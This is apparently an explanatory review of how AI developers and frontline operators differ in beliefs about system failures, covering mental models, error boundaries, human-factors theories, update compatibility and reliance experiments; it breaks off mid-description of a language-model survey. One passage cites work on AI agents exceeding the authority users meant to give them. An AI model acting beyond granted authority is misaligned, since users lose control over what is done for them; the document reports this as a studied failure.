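# How AI developers and frontline operators differ in their beliefs about when a system fails

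## What developers and operators believe about failure

The people who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system and the people who work with it often hold different beliefs about when it will fail. The developer is the person or company that builds, trains and tests the system, including a firm that builds a product on another firm's model. The operator, such as a nurse, driver, caseworker, analyst or programmer, works with the system's output on real cases. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and employs or directs the operators. A mismatch is a difference between developers' and operators' beliefs about a system's failures. Either side may be wrong, and sometimes both are.

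Mismatches between developers' and operators' beliefs about failure matter because human oversight depends on those beliefs. Oversight means watching an AI system's work and correcting, overriding or stopping it when needed. Developers add safeguards where they expect the system to fail, and operators, who rarely have time to check everything, check where they expect it to fail. Some laws now rely on human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

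The same paper describes a useful running example, in which a hospital uses a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and scores the probability of an acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding inside the skull). Radiologists and emergency clinicians review the flags, read the images and decide quickly what to do. The software company is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the operator. This section adds a hypothetical weakness to the example. The tool is wrong on 2% of routine scans. On scans of patients who have had brain surgery, about one scan in ten, it is wrong 40% of the time because the training data included few such patients.

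That weakness is a failure mode, meaning a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a working rule that a failure mode should be broad enough to recur across tasks and users, and narrow enough to "admit a specific mitigation". Two incidents belong to different modes if the mitigation for one would not catch the other. "Poor performance" is too vague to act on, but "misreads scans after brain surgery" meets the rule because the hospital could send those scans to a senior radiologist.

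The error boundary is the line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. In the clinic, whether a scan is post-surgical only roughly predicts the tool's errors, since the tool reads 60% of post-surgical scans correctly and gets a few routine ones wrong. A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives a simple formal version, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which maps each input *x* to "trust" or "do not trust". A perfect *m* would match the error boundary exactly. A radiologist whose *m* returns T for every scan will accept wrong output (over-reliance), and one whose *m* returns F too often will reject correct output (under-reliance).

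The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote in *Some Observations on Mental Models* that people are more certain of some parts of what they know about a device than others, and often doubt the parts they have right. A yes-or-no map of a person's mental model leaves out these differences in certainty.

### What each side learns from

Developers learn mainly from test sets, error logs and their own design intent. A test set is a collection of cases with known answers that the developer keeps out of training. It may hold thousands of scans, but how much the developer learns from it depends on how they divide up the results. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends breaking accuracy down by sub-population and comparing the training and validation data with data from the setting where the system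 will be used. A company that skips both steps knows its tool's overall accuracy, say 94%, but little about which groups or settings produce more errors.

Error logs cover real use, but they record only the failures that the software detected or somebody reported, so a missed haemorrhage that nobody noticed leaves no entry. Developers fill the gaps with what they designed the system to do, which can mislead them. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes the designer's model of an industrial plant as an idealisation formed before the plant is built. Designers work with averages, so they may give a valve a single closing time even though real valves close at different speeds.

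Operators learn about a system from training, from the interface and from the cases they happen to see, which accumulate slowly. If a radiologist reads 50 scans with the tool, about five will be of post-surgical patients, and the tool will go wrong on two of those and perhaps one of the other 45. Three errors are weak evidence for any pattern, and the radiologist may not hear of all three. If a missed bleed is discovered at another hospital a week later, the radiologist never finds out. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators in process plants likewise develop working knowledge of a system only by using it and getting feedback on whether that knowledge was any good.

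Training makes up for some of this. But as Leveson points out, formal training starts from the designer's model, and updates to it always lag behind the system. Training can therefore pass a developer's mistake on to the operator as an instruction.

Operators also form beliefs about a product from its interface and everything else that surrounds it. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman calls this the system image: the look of the device, the manual, the website, the sales literature, press articles and experience with similar things. When he watched experienced users of pocket calculators, those who knew several machines mixed up their features and pressed the CLEAR button repeatedly on machines that did not need it. The habit took little effort and did no harm on any model. An operator can therefore act safely on a wrong belief, and a developer who looked only at the behaviour would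 never discover it.

Operators may also expect an AI to behave as a person would. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) lists this expectation among the reasons operators struggle to form good mental models of AI. *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman) gives the example of people riding in semi-autonomous cars, who may assume that the car detects everything they can see. A radiologist may likewise assume that the cases a junior colleague finds difficult are also difficult for the tool.

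Developers have many cases with known answers, but these were collected earlier and usually somewhere other than where the system is used. Operators have cases from where it is used, but only a few, and often without known answers.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes only the developer knows of a failure. Suppose the company's tests revealed the weakness on post-surgical scans, but the finding is in a technical file that no radiologist has opened. A company may sell a tool with a known defect because, according to Cabrera and colleagues, developers often cannot repair a learned model the way a programmer repairs a line of code. They cite interviews in which practitioners fixed one problem and saw the model start to fail in unrelated ways, and another study in which practitioners limited updates for fear of breaking something. The extra training data needed for a repair may also be expensive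 or hard to find. Known failures therefore reach customers, and operators learn of them only if someone tells them. Amershi and colleagues describe this gap in knowledge with the semi-autonomous cars of the late 2010s, many of which tracked moving objects but ignored stationary ones. Drivers who knew this would have had a better chance of taking over in time.

Operators know of other failures that never reach the developer. The radiologists may find that on busy nights the tool's flags arrive after they have already made the decision. The company doesn't see this problem because its test set has no queue. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) is a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps. It explains why tests overlook a whole class of such problems, since many of the failures it lists are failures only in light of what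 the user expected. Earlier work that it builds on found that users often felt regret when an agent exceeded the authority they meant to give it, even when the final output counted as a success, so a benchmark that scores only the final output would not record those failures.

A change in how people use a product can create the same gap. Leveson gives the example of pacemakers. Engineers analysed the hazards assuming that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children.

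Developers and operators may also both know of a failure but disagree about how often it happens or how easy it is to see. In the company's test set, one scan in ten is post-surgical, and the tool's overall error rate is 5.8%. At a neurosurgical centre the share might be three in ten, which would raise the same tool's error rate to 13.4%. Both figures would be correct. Disagreements about visibility are harder to settle with numbers. The developer may believe that a wrong flag on a post-surgical scan stands out, while to the radiologist it looks like any other flag.

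The failures a group mentions are a doubtful guide to the ones it expects. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants most often mentioned failures in how developers build and evaluate systems, but they rated failures in how people use those systems as most likely. News coverage may have raised those ratings, and the choice of scenarios may explain part of the difference.

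Finally, each side may assume that the other will catch the failure. The company expects radiologists to look closely at anyone with a surgical history, while the radiologists expect the company to have dealt with such patients before selling the tool. Both sides may understand the tool correctly but be mistaken about each other. Leveson reports two cases of this kind of mistaken assumption, though neither involves AI or a split between developer and operator. A typing error on a data tape led to the loss of a Milstar satellite. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each testing group assumed another group was doing it. At an iron and steel plant, a signal showing the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because two departments each waited for the other to fix it.

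Gaube and colleagues describe a division of AI oversight that risks the same problem. Operators monitor individual outputs, domain experts review borderline cases, developers analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between developers and front-line staff. They insist that each task be assigned explicitly.

Developers and operators can agree about when a system fails and still be wrong. If neither group knows about a failure, there is no mismatch, because they hold the same belief.

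### What a wrong belief costs

In the clinic example, which uses invented numbers, how many errors a radiologist catches depends heavily on which scans they check. Of 1,000 scans, 900 are routine and 100 are post-surgical. The tool gets 18 of the routine scans wrong (2% of 900) and 40 of the post-surgical ones (40% of 100), for a total of 58 errors. The radiologist has time to check 100 scans closely and catches 90% of the errors in them.

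| Scans checked | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 post-surgical | 40 | 36 | 22 |
| 50 post-surgical, 50 routine | 21 | 18.9 | about 39 |
| 100 at random | 5.8 | 5.2 | about 53 |
| 100 routine | 2 | 1.8 | about 56 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 58 |

The same hour of work can remove 36 errors or fewer than two, depending on how it is spent. If the company knows of the weakness but doesn't tell the radiologist, who then checks at random, about 31 more errors are missed in every 1,000 scans. If each side leaves the checking to the other, all 58 errors are missed.

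Checking carefully hardly makes up for checking the wrong scans. A tired radiologist who catches only 13% of the 40 errors in the post-surgical scans finds as many errors as a careful one who catches 90% of those in a random sample (0.13 × 40 = 5.2). The advantage of checking post-surgical scans depends on how much higher the tool's error rate is on them, and it disappears if the rates are equal. The radiologist must also be able to identify these scans in advance, which is easy when the patient's record mentions the operation and much harder when it does not.

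A confidence score can partly substitute for knowledge of the error boundary if it has good discrimination, meaning that it separates correct answers from wrong ones. Good calibration, a close match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is not enough. Suppose the tool reported 94% confidence in every answer. It would be right on 942 of the 1,000 scans, so its calibration would be almost perfect. But correct and wrong answers would have the same score, so a radiologist using it to choose 100 scans would do no better than chance.

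### Four theories from human factors

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were explaining gaps of this kind long before hospitals bought AI tools. Norman's account, the simplest, places the designer's model, the system image and the user's model at the corners of a triangle. Designers expect the user's model to match their own, but they cannot talk to users directly, so users have to form their model from the system image alone.

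The standard example is Norman's old refrigerator, which had one control marked "freezer" and another marked "refrigerator". The labels suggested two independent thermostats, but there was only one thermostat and one cooling unit, and the other control divided the cold air between the compartments. If this account is right, operators' mistakes should follow whatever the interface suggests, and a more accurate interface should reduce them. A tool that shows the same green tick on every scan encourages radiologists to trust it equally on every scan. Adding a warning to post-surgical scans should lead them to direct more of their checks to those scans.

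Essence of Software's *Conceptual models* disputes Norman's diagnosis. It argues that new labels could make the suggested model true, but the refrigerator would be no easier to set because the controls themselves are unsuitable. On this reading, Norman largely takes the underlying mechanism for granted and works only on its presentation. Norman partly concedes the point, acknowledging that even with the correct model in mind, it was impossible to discover which control did what, and that each trial took 24 hours to show a result. The objection also applies to oversight, because knowing about the weakness does not help a radiologist prevent harm if there is no time to reread the scan.

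Bainbridge started from the work that automation leaves for people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adopts Bainbridge's sense of an irony as a solution that expands a problem. Designers who regard operators as unreliable make errors too, which can be a major source of operating problems. When designers try to eliminate the operator, they still leave behind the tasks they could not work out how to automate. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working.

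Operators of good systems can be expected to know the least about failure. Skills fade without practice, and people cannot sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. In the clinic, if the company improved the tool until it made six errors in 1,000 scans, a radiologist reading 50 of them would probably see no errors. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Instructors can simulate rare events that trainees have never met, but not faults that nobody knows about.

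Leveson gives the most general account, in which every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model does not match the process's actual state. The controller may then give an unsafe command, fail to give a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long. The radiologist may make similar errors, such as overriding a correct flag, accepting a missed bleed, asking for a second reading after the patient has gone home, or giving up double-checking after a good month.

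Unlike Norman, Leveson holds that the designer's model of the system can be wrong, as can the operator's. It follows that gaps should widen whenever the system or one of the models changes and the others do not. It also follows that operators can keep their models current only by testing them, which sometimes means crossing the boundary of safe behaviour. Automation that prevents them from experimenting should therefore leave them with outdated beliefs. Leveson also warns that hindsight affects how people judge operators who depart from the prescribed procedure. If the operators turn out to be right, people say they were doing their job, but if they turn out to be wrong, they often get the blame, even if their beliefs were reasonable given the information they had.

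Frontline operators know their own situation well but can lack information about the rest of the system. Some theorists of high-reliability organisations have argued roughly that people at the front line know best, pointing to aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson replies that this works because an aborted landing at sea is almost always safe. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy city airport may fly towards another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and has no way of knowing it. Similarly, the radiologist sees every detail of one patient but not the tool's error rate across fifty hospitals.

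Parasuraman and Riley (1997) focused more on what people do because of their beliefs. They define use as voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. Disuse is neglecting it, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Lee and See (2004) cite both cases in *Trust in Automation*. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

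Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the condition was. Suppose that 20 of the 900 routine scans contain a haemorrhage, and that the tool's 18 errors are one missed bleed and 17 false alarms. The tool then raises 36 flags, 17 of them wrong. The company correctly reports an error rate of 2%, while the radiologist finds, also correctly, that nearly half the flags are false and begins to ignore them.

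The scheme is weaker at predicting whether a particular operator will misuse or disuse a system. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical air traffic control tool whose recommendations the controller cannot understand in time. One controller may learn to ignore the tool, which is disuse, and another may follow it without understanding it, which is misuse. Parasuraman and Riley themselves warn that individuals differ so much that their use of automation is hard to predict.

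The theories differ on whether the gap would close if the company told the radiologists everything it knew. It largely would on Norman's account. Bainbridge would expect the knowledge to fade without practice, and Parasuraman and Riley would still worry about workload and false alarms. For Leveson, the answer depends on whether the company is right about its own tool.

### Where learned systems strain the theories

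Leveson's doubt becomes central with learned models. The theories were developed for machines whose behaviour somebody had specified. The developer of a learned model chooses the data and the training method, but the model's behaviour results from training. Cabrera and colleagues redraw Norman's diagram to show that an AI model does not directly represent its developer's intent, so developers have to test it to work out what it has learned. Amershi and colleagues give the example of a dog classifier, which may learn to recognise huskies by the snow on the ground and not by their faces. The design documents would not mention snow, so the developer would have to discover the problem by testing.

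Like a user, the developer thus builds a mental model from a sample of cases. This weakens Norman's remedy, because a system image that conveyed the designer's model perfectly would also convey the designer's errors. It also makes averages a less reliable guide. Leveson's valves vary around their average closing time, but a learned model's errors can cluster. The model can have an error rate of 40% in one group of patients and 2% in another, and the average of 5.8% describes neither group.

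In Bainbridge's monitoring problem, a computer applies fully specified rules faster than any person can check, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. A learned model has no written rules to check against, even slowly. Amershi and colleagues argue that its failures also go beyond Bainbridge's classic irony because people and machines perceive different things. A sticker on a road sign can make a car's vision system miss the sign. A driver who sees the sign clearly gets no hint of this failure, and experience with human mistakes is little help in predicting it.

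Leveson's framework needs the least adjustment, because it already allows for developers who are wrong about their own system. But it still relies on requirements. *Engineering a Safer World* traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and it calls a specification complete if it can distinguish the desired behaviour from that of any undesired program. Nobody can write such a specification for "finds haemorrhages". Developers use training examples instead, which don't define the desired behaviour for cases they leave out. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, makes a related criticism of most safety engineering tools, which are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

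Misuse also becomes harder to define. Larwood and colleagues recast it as a question of whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended. They note that people can easily take highly autonomous systems beyond their intended scope. The question can be answered for a haemorrhage detector, but a hospital might use a general-purpose language model for both letters and drug doses, and the designer's intent may be too loosely defined to settle whether either use is misuse.

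Retraining can make an operator's correct belief about when a system fails out of date. Amershi and colleagues warn that a more accurate update can lead to worse results if the new version fails where the old one was reliable. Suppose an update to the haemorrhage tool cuts the error rate from 40% to 5% on post-surgical scans and from 2% to 1% on most routine scans, but the new version is wrong on 30% of 100 routine scans from one make of scanner. Total errors fall from 58 to 43 (5 + 8 + 30). A radiologist who still checks the post-surgical scans catches four or five errors and leaves about 39, compared with 22 before the update. Checking the scans from that make of scanner instead would have left 16. The company cannot simply announce the change, because nobody designed it. Unless the test set includes scans from that make of scanner, the company will have to learn about the problem from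 radiologists.

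## Experiments with AI that gives advice

After an update, operators have to relearn where their tool fails. This is hard to study in a hospital, where nobody knows the tool's true error boundary and radiologists differ in skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) avoided both problems by using a game in which the researchers set the boundary themselves. The paper and a companion study of updates began a line of laboratory work on how people learn to tell when an AI system's advice is wrong.

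### Learning where Marvin fails

The game imitates an assembly line. Objects arrive one at a time, and the player must decide whether each is defective. An AI adviser named Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing earns nothing. The player sees the result after every choice. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so players could not learn to recognise a defective object and could earn money only by learning when Marvin errs.

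With these payoffs, if Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. In the study of updates, Marvin starts out right exactly 80% of the time, so a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average, the same as a player who always computes. A player who knows the boundary perfectly earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

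Each boundary was a rule about visible features, for example that Marvin is wrong about every blue square. The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. On average the workers learned, and their earnings moved towards those of a player who knew the rule. The learning could be uneven, though. One worker faced a Marvin that failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on those but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Only after several more losses did the worker distrust its advice on small circles of any colour. Similarly, a radiologist who has seen the haemorrhage tool misread a scan after tumour surgery might distrust it for those patients but not realise that it has the same weakness after other brain operations.

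The researchers then varied the rule, the number of features and the randomness of the errors.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate rules instead of one (red squares and also small circles) | Lower team scores |
| More visible features on each object | Generally lower team scores |
| More conditions within a single rule | Higher team scores, because the errors were more specific |
| Errors on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fit the rule, and none elsewhere | Harder to learn, but choices still improved over time |
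| Errors on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and on 15% of the rest | Little improvement, with about half of players choosing correctly |

The last row is the most relevant to real tools, because their errors are seldom confined to cases that fit a rule. The hypothetical haemorrhage tool, for instance, also gets a few routine scans wrong. But the payoffs may explain part of the poor result. When Marvin never errs on objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on them is worth 4 cents on average. When it errs on 15% of them, accepting its advice is worth only 1 cent, so a player who stopped using Marvin altogether lost very little.

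Errors can also look random to one person and regular to another. Bansal and colleagues point out that a model may use features that the person cannot see, so cases that differ for the model look identical to its user. A person may also have information that the model lacks, as when a doctor knows that a patient skips medication but the health record does not mention it. A developer could therefore describe exactly when a system fails without helping operators. For example, a radiologist cannot use a warning that the system fails on scans from one make of scanner if the screen does not show the make.

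The study probably makes learning look easier than it was. To remove spam, the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers, some of whom may have played honestly but never found the rule.

According to the paper, developers should weigh the predictability of errors alongside accuracy, and should sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model. Suppose one tool makes 60 errors in 1,000 scans, scattered at random, and another makes 80, all among 100 scans that the radiologist can identify in advance. A radiologist who can check 100 scans and catches 90% of the errors in them leaves about 55 errors with the first tool and 8 with the second.

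### When a better version makes the team worse

In the companion study, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues examined what happens when an update changes which cases a system gets wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the full account, and *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* is a shorter version. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a tool for elderly patients and does not know that a new version, though more accurate overall, errs on them.

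An experiment tested the idea in the same game. Players completed 150 rounds, and at round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the rule for when Marvin failed stayed the same. For another it became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. A third group got a new rule under which Marvin failed on objects it had previously judged correctly. The update without new errors improved team performance. The update with new errors left players worse off than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the rule again.

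To measure this effect, the researchers defined a compatibility score. Let *h*₁ be the old version and *h*₂ the new one, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) equal 1 if *u* is the right action for input *x* and 0 if it is not. The score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) / Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 objects and the new one on 85. If the new version is right on all of the original 80 and 5 others, its compatibility score is 1. If it is right on only 68 of the original 80 and 17 others, its score is 68/80 = 0.85. A player who has learned exactly when the old version is right accepts Marvin's advice on those 80 objects and earns 320 cents. Suppose the player keeps accepting advice on the same 80 objects after the update. If the update is compatible, the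 player still earns 320 cents and can earn more by learning about the 5 corrections. If it is incompatible, the player earns 68 × 4 − 12 × 16 = 80 cents, which is $2.40 less per 100 objects even though the two updates are equally accurate.

An overall score can also hide a loss concentrated in one group of cases. The clinic's update, which cut total errors from 58 to 43, has a high overall score, between 0.95 and 0.97 depending on how many of the new version's errors the old version also made. But on the 100 routine scans from one make of scanner, the new version keeps only about 70% of the old version's correct answers. A developer would need to calculate the score for each group of scans to see this.

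The researchers also changed how the new version is trained. Ordinary training minimises a loss *L*, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They added a penalty called dissonance:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ · *D*, where *D* = *L* if the old version was right on that example and 0 otherwise

The loss on an example that the old version got right is multiplied by 1 + λ. If the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, the loss without this multiplier is about 1.6. With λ set to 2, the loss is about 4.8 if the old version got the example right and still about 1.6 otherwise. The developer chooses λ and, by raising it, gives up more accuracy to avoid new errors.

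Ordinary retraining often scored poorly on compatibility. The researchers trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. They did this for three prediction tasks and two kinds of model, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Model | ROC area, old to new | Compatibility |
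|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

The size of an improvement does not predict compatibility. On hospital deaths, the neural network improved more than the logistic regression and kept far more of its earlier correct answers. The score of 0.40 is startling, since by the formula the better model fails on 60% of the cases that the old one got right. But the score may not mean this, because the paper also states that it is 0 when all the new version's errors are new, which does not follow from the formula. That description fits a different measure, the share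 of the new version's errors that the old version also made, on which 0.40 would be much less alarming. The update also increased the training set from 200 examples to 5,000, a bigger change than many routine updates make.

With the penalty added, logistic regression could gain some compatibility with little loss in performance, though high compatibility meant a larger loss. Two other penalties, which trained the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was poorly calibrated.

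The compatibility score is practical because a developer can calculate it from test data without speaking to operators, but it assumes that operators trust the old version wherever it was right. A new error does more harm where an operator has stopped checking than where they already double-check. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, took up this problem and looked for a better balance between compatibility and accuracy for the individual user.

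### Which errors change people's behaviour

Later experiments varied the kind of error as well as the rule behind it. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) gave 68 participants a collision-avoidance aid for drones that tended either to miss hazards or to raise false alarms. Earlier research had indicated that misses and false alarms have uneven effects on compliance (acting when the aid raises an alarm) and reliance (holding back when it stays silent). It was unclear whether this happens because some errors are easier to notice or because people come to trust the aid differently. A single measure of "trust" would not separate compliance from reliance, since a radiologist can ignore the haemorrhage tool's flags and still believe its all-clears.

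People also have expectations about which tasks should be hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on easy diagrams, who bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw failures on hard ones, who bid 25.

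Average bids were only 6 cents lower after five failures than after one. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. But participants had to write their own prompts, so they had some reason to expect different results. The average bid also doesn't show whether people learned which tasks the tool failed on. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged.

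Anthis and colleagues suggest that people need to see the pattern of failure clearly, and that matching their expectations is only one way to achieve this. People know what pocket calculators can do, for example, even though calculators are nothing like people. This fits the results with Marvin, where players could learn arbitrary rules as long as the rules were simple and reliable.

Knowing how a system works may not help people deal with its failures. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) gave 48 people different descriptions of a writing assistant and asked them to write a cover letter with it. The assistant occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. People given a description of its structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study was small and needs repeating, but it is evidence against the assumption that developers prepare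 operators for a system's failures by explaining how it works.

*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors study published in July 2026, notes that little research has yet compared different patterns of error. The study starts from the same premise as the work with Marvin seven years earlier, that a team's performance depends on people detecting errors and understanding the system's behaviour as well as on the AI's accuracy.

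### Wrong advice to people who can do the task

Unlike Marvin's players, most operators have their own judgement to fall back on, but wrong advice can still leave people worse off than no advice. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, some with a simulated adviser that was wrong about one type of pattern. People working alone misclassified 4% of those patterns, and people with the adviser misclassified 35%. Warning participants about the risk of AI error reduced the figure only to 32%. The warning made more difference in a second phase, when error rates were 24% without it, 15% with it and 6% for people who had worked alone throughout. The adviser helped on the mirror-image pattern, which people working alone misclassified 13% of the time.

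Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a similar contrast in an experiment on predicting whether patients were heading towards an emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but when the algorithm was most wrong, performance degraded by more than 100%, even when data on display did not support the prediction.

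Even a very capable assistant can also hurt performance if people do not realise that it is telling them something they already know, according to *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a November 2026 WebWire press release about an MIT study. A radiologist may take the tool's agreement as an independent second opinion when both have relied on the same feature of the scan.

The study closest to clinical practice used a real model that performed poorly on hospital images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, trained a neural network on a public collection of about 40,000 X-ray images of arms, hands and shoulders. They report that it performed well on its test set, but it was right about only 12 (57%) of 21 examinations chosen at random from an Australian hospital's images. Answering "normal" every time would have been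 equally accurate, since 12 of the 21 showed no abnormality. In one case the network gave a wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

Fifty-four radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers each saw three examinations. They gave a diagnosis, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the network, and then its diagnosis and confidence. When the network was right, their average accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, and it fell more among students (9.6 percentage points) than among radiographers (4.3). Only the improvement was statistically significant.

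Before seeing any advice, participants did better on the examinations that the network got wrong than on those it got right. The network's errors therefore fell where people needed its help least, and errors do the least harm there if people know to keep their own answer. Participants had little chance to learn when to do so, because each saw only three examinations and the researchers never told them the correct diagnoses. They still became warier of AI in general, with their trust falling from about 4 to just over 3 on a scale of 0 to 5, but they did not learn which cases called for caution.

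### How far the laboratory results carry

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can change one property of an AI's errors, assign people to conditions at random, and attribute a difference in performance to that property. They also know when the AI fails, at least when they have built it, so they can identify a participant's mistaken belief even if it has not yet caused a loss. Researchers who study systems in everyday use rarely have either advantage.

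But the game offers unusually good conditions for learning. When the AI is 80% accurate, a player encounters about 30 errors in 150 rounds and learns of each one immediately. A radiologist reading 150 scans with the hypothetical haemorrhage tool encounters about nine errors and may never learn of some of them. If people struggle to learn a slightly random boundary in the game, operators should find it even harder.

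People might catch more or fewer of an AI's mistakes at work than in these experiments. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that people matched faces much less accurately when the AI's advice was wrong. It also notes that mistakes had no consequences for the participants, who may have agreed with the AI because they had little reason to look harder. Professionals have more reason to check, but they also face queues and interruptions. Many of Rainey and colleagues' participants were trained radiographers, but over 40% of the whole sample read the X-rays on a mobile phone, which no hospital would accept for diagnosis.

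Choices also give only indirect evidence of beliefs. A player who presses "compute" for every small circle may think that Marvin fails on all small shapes, and researchers cannot detect this mistake in the log until a small square appears. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies that tried to find out what people believe about AI systems, describes the concept of a mental model as fragmented and the methods for studying it as diverse.

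None of these experiments measured what developers believe. The researchers who wrote Marvin's rule knew exactly when it would fail, which no developer of a learned model knows. The game therefore measures how far a user's beliefs are from the truth, which is the same as how far they are from the developer's beliefs only if the developer is right. Rainey and colleagues came closest to testing developers' beliefs, because their network did well on the evidence a developer would have had and badly on the hospital's images. They could have tested those beliefs directly by asking the people who built the network to predict its score on those 21 examinations before running it.

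## Experiments with language models

Unlike Marvin, a general-purpose language model has no error boundary that a user could learn from a few cases. People can ask it anything, in any wording, and they can't see much of what determines whether the answer is right, such as how often the topic came up in the training data. Researchers speak of a "jagged frontier" because models fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. Anthis and colleagues mention models that could summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages but miscounted the letters in common words or failed a rephrased riddle.

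Checking answers one at a time is a slow way to learn how reliable a model is. To be 95% sure that a model errs on fewer than one in ten questions of a given kind, a user needs to see 29 correct answers in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. For 79 kinds of task, the number in the survey described next, the user would have to verify almost 2,300 answers. Even then, errors could cluster in one type of case, as the haemorrhage tool's errors do in post-surgical scans. In practice, people extrapolate from the few answers they have seen. A doctor who has seen a language model write three good discharge letters has to guess whether it can also convert a drug dose.

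### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured guesses of this kind. Let *b*(*x*) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that a model will answer question *x* correctly, and let *b*(*x* | *x*′) be that belief after the person has seen how the model answered another question, *x*′. The difference is what the person inferred from the first answer about the second:

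Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

In an online survey, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw a model's response to a different question, and then revised the estimate. The survey did not name a model. The questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks its makers chose because language models did poorly on them. The researchers collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates.

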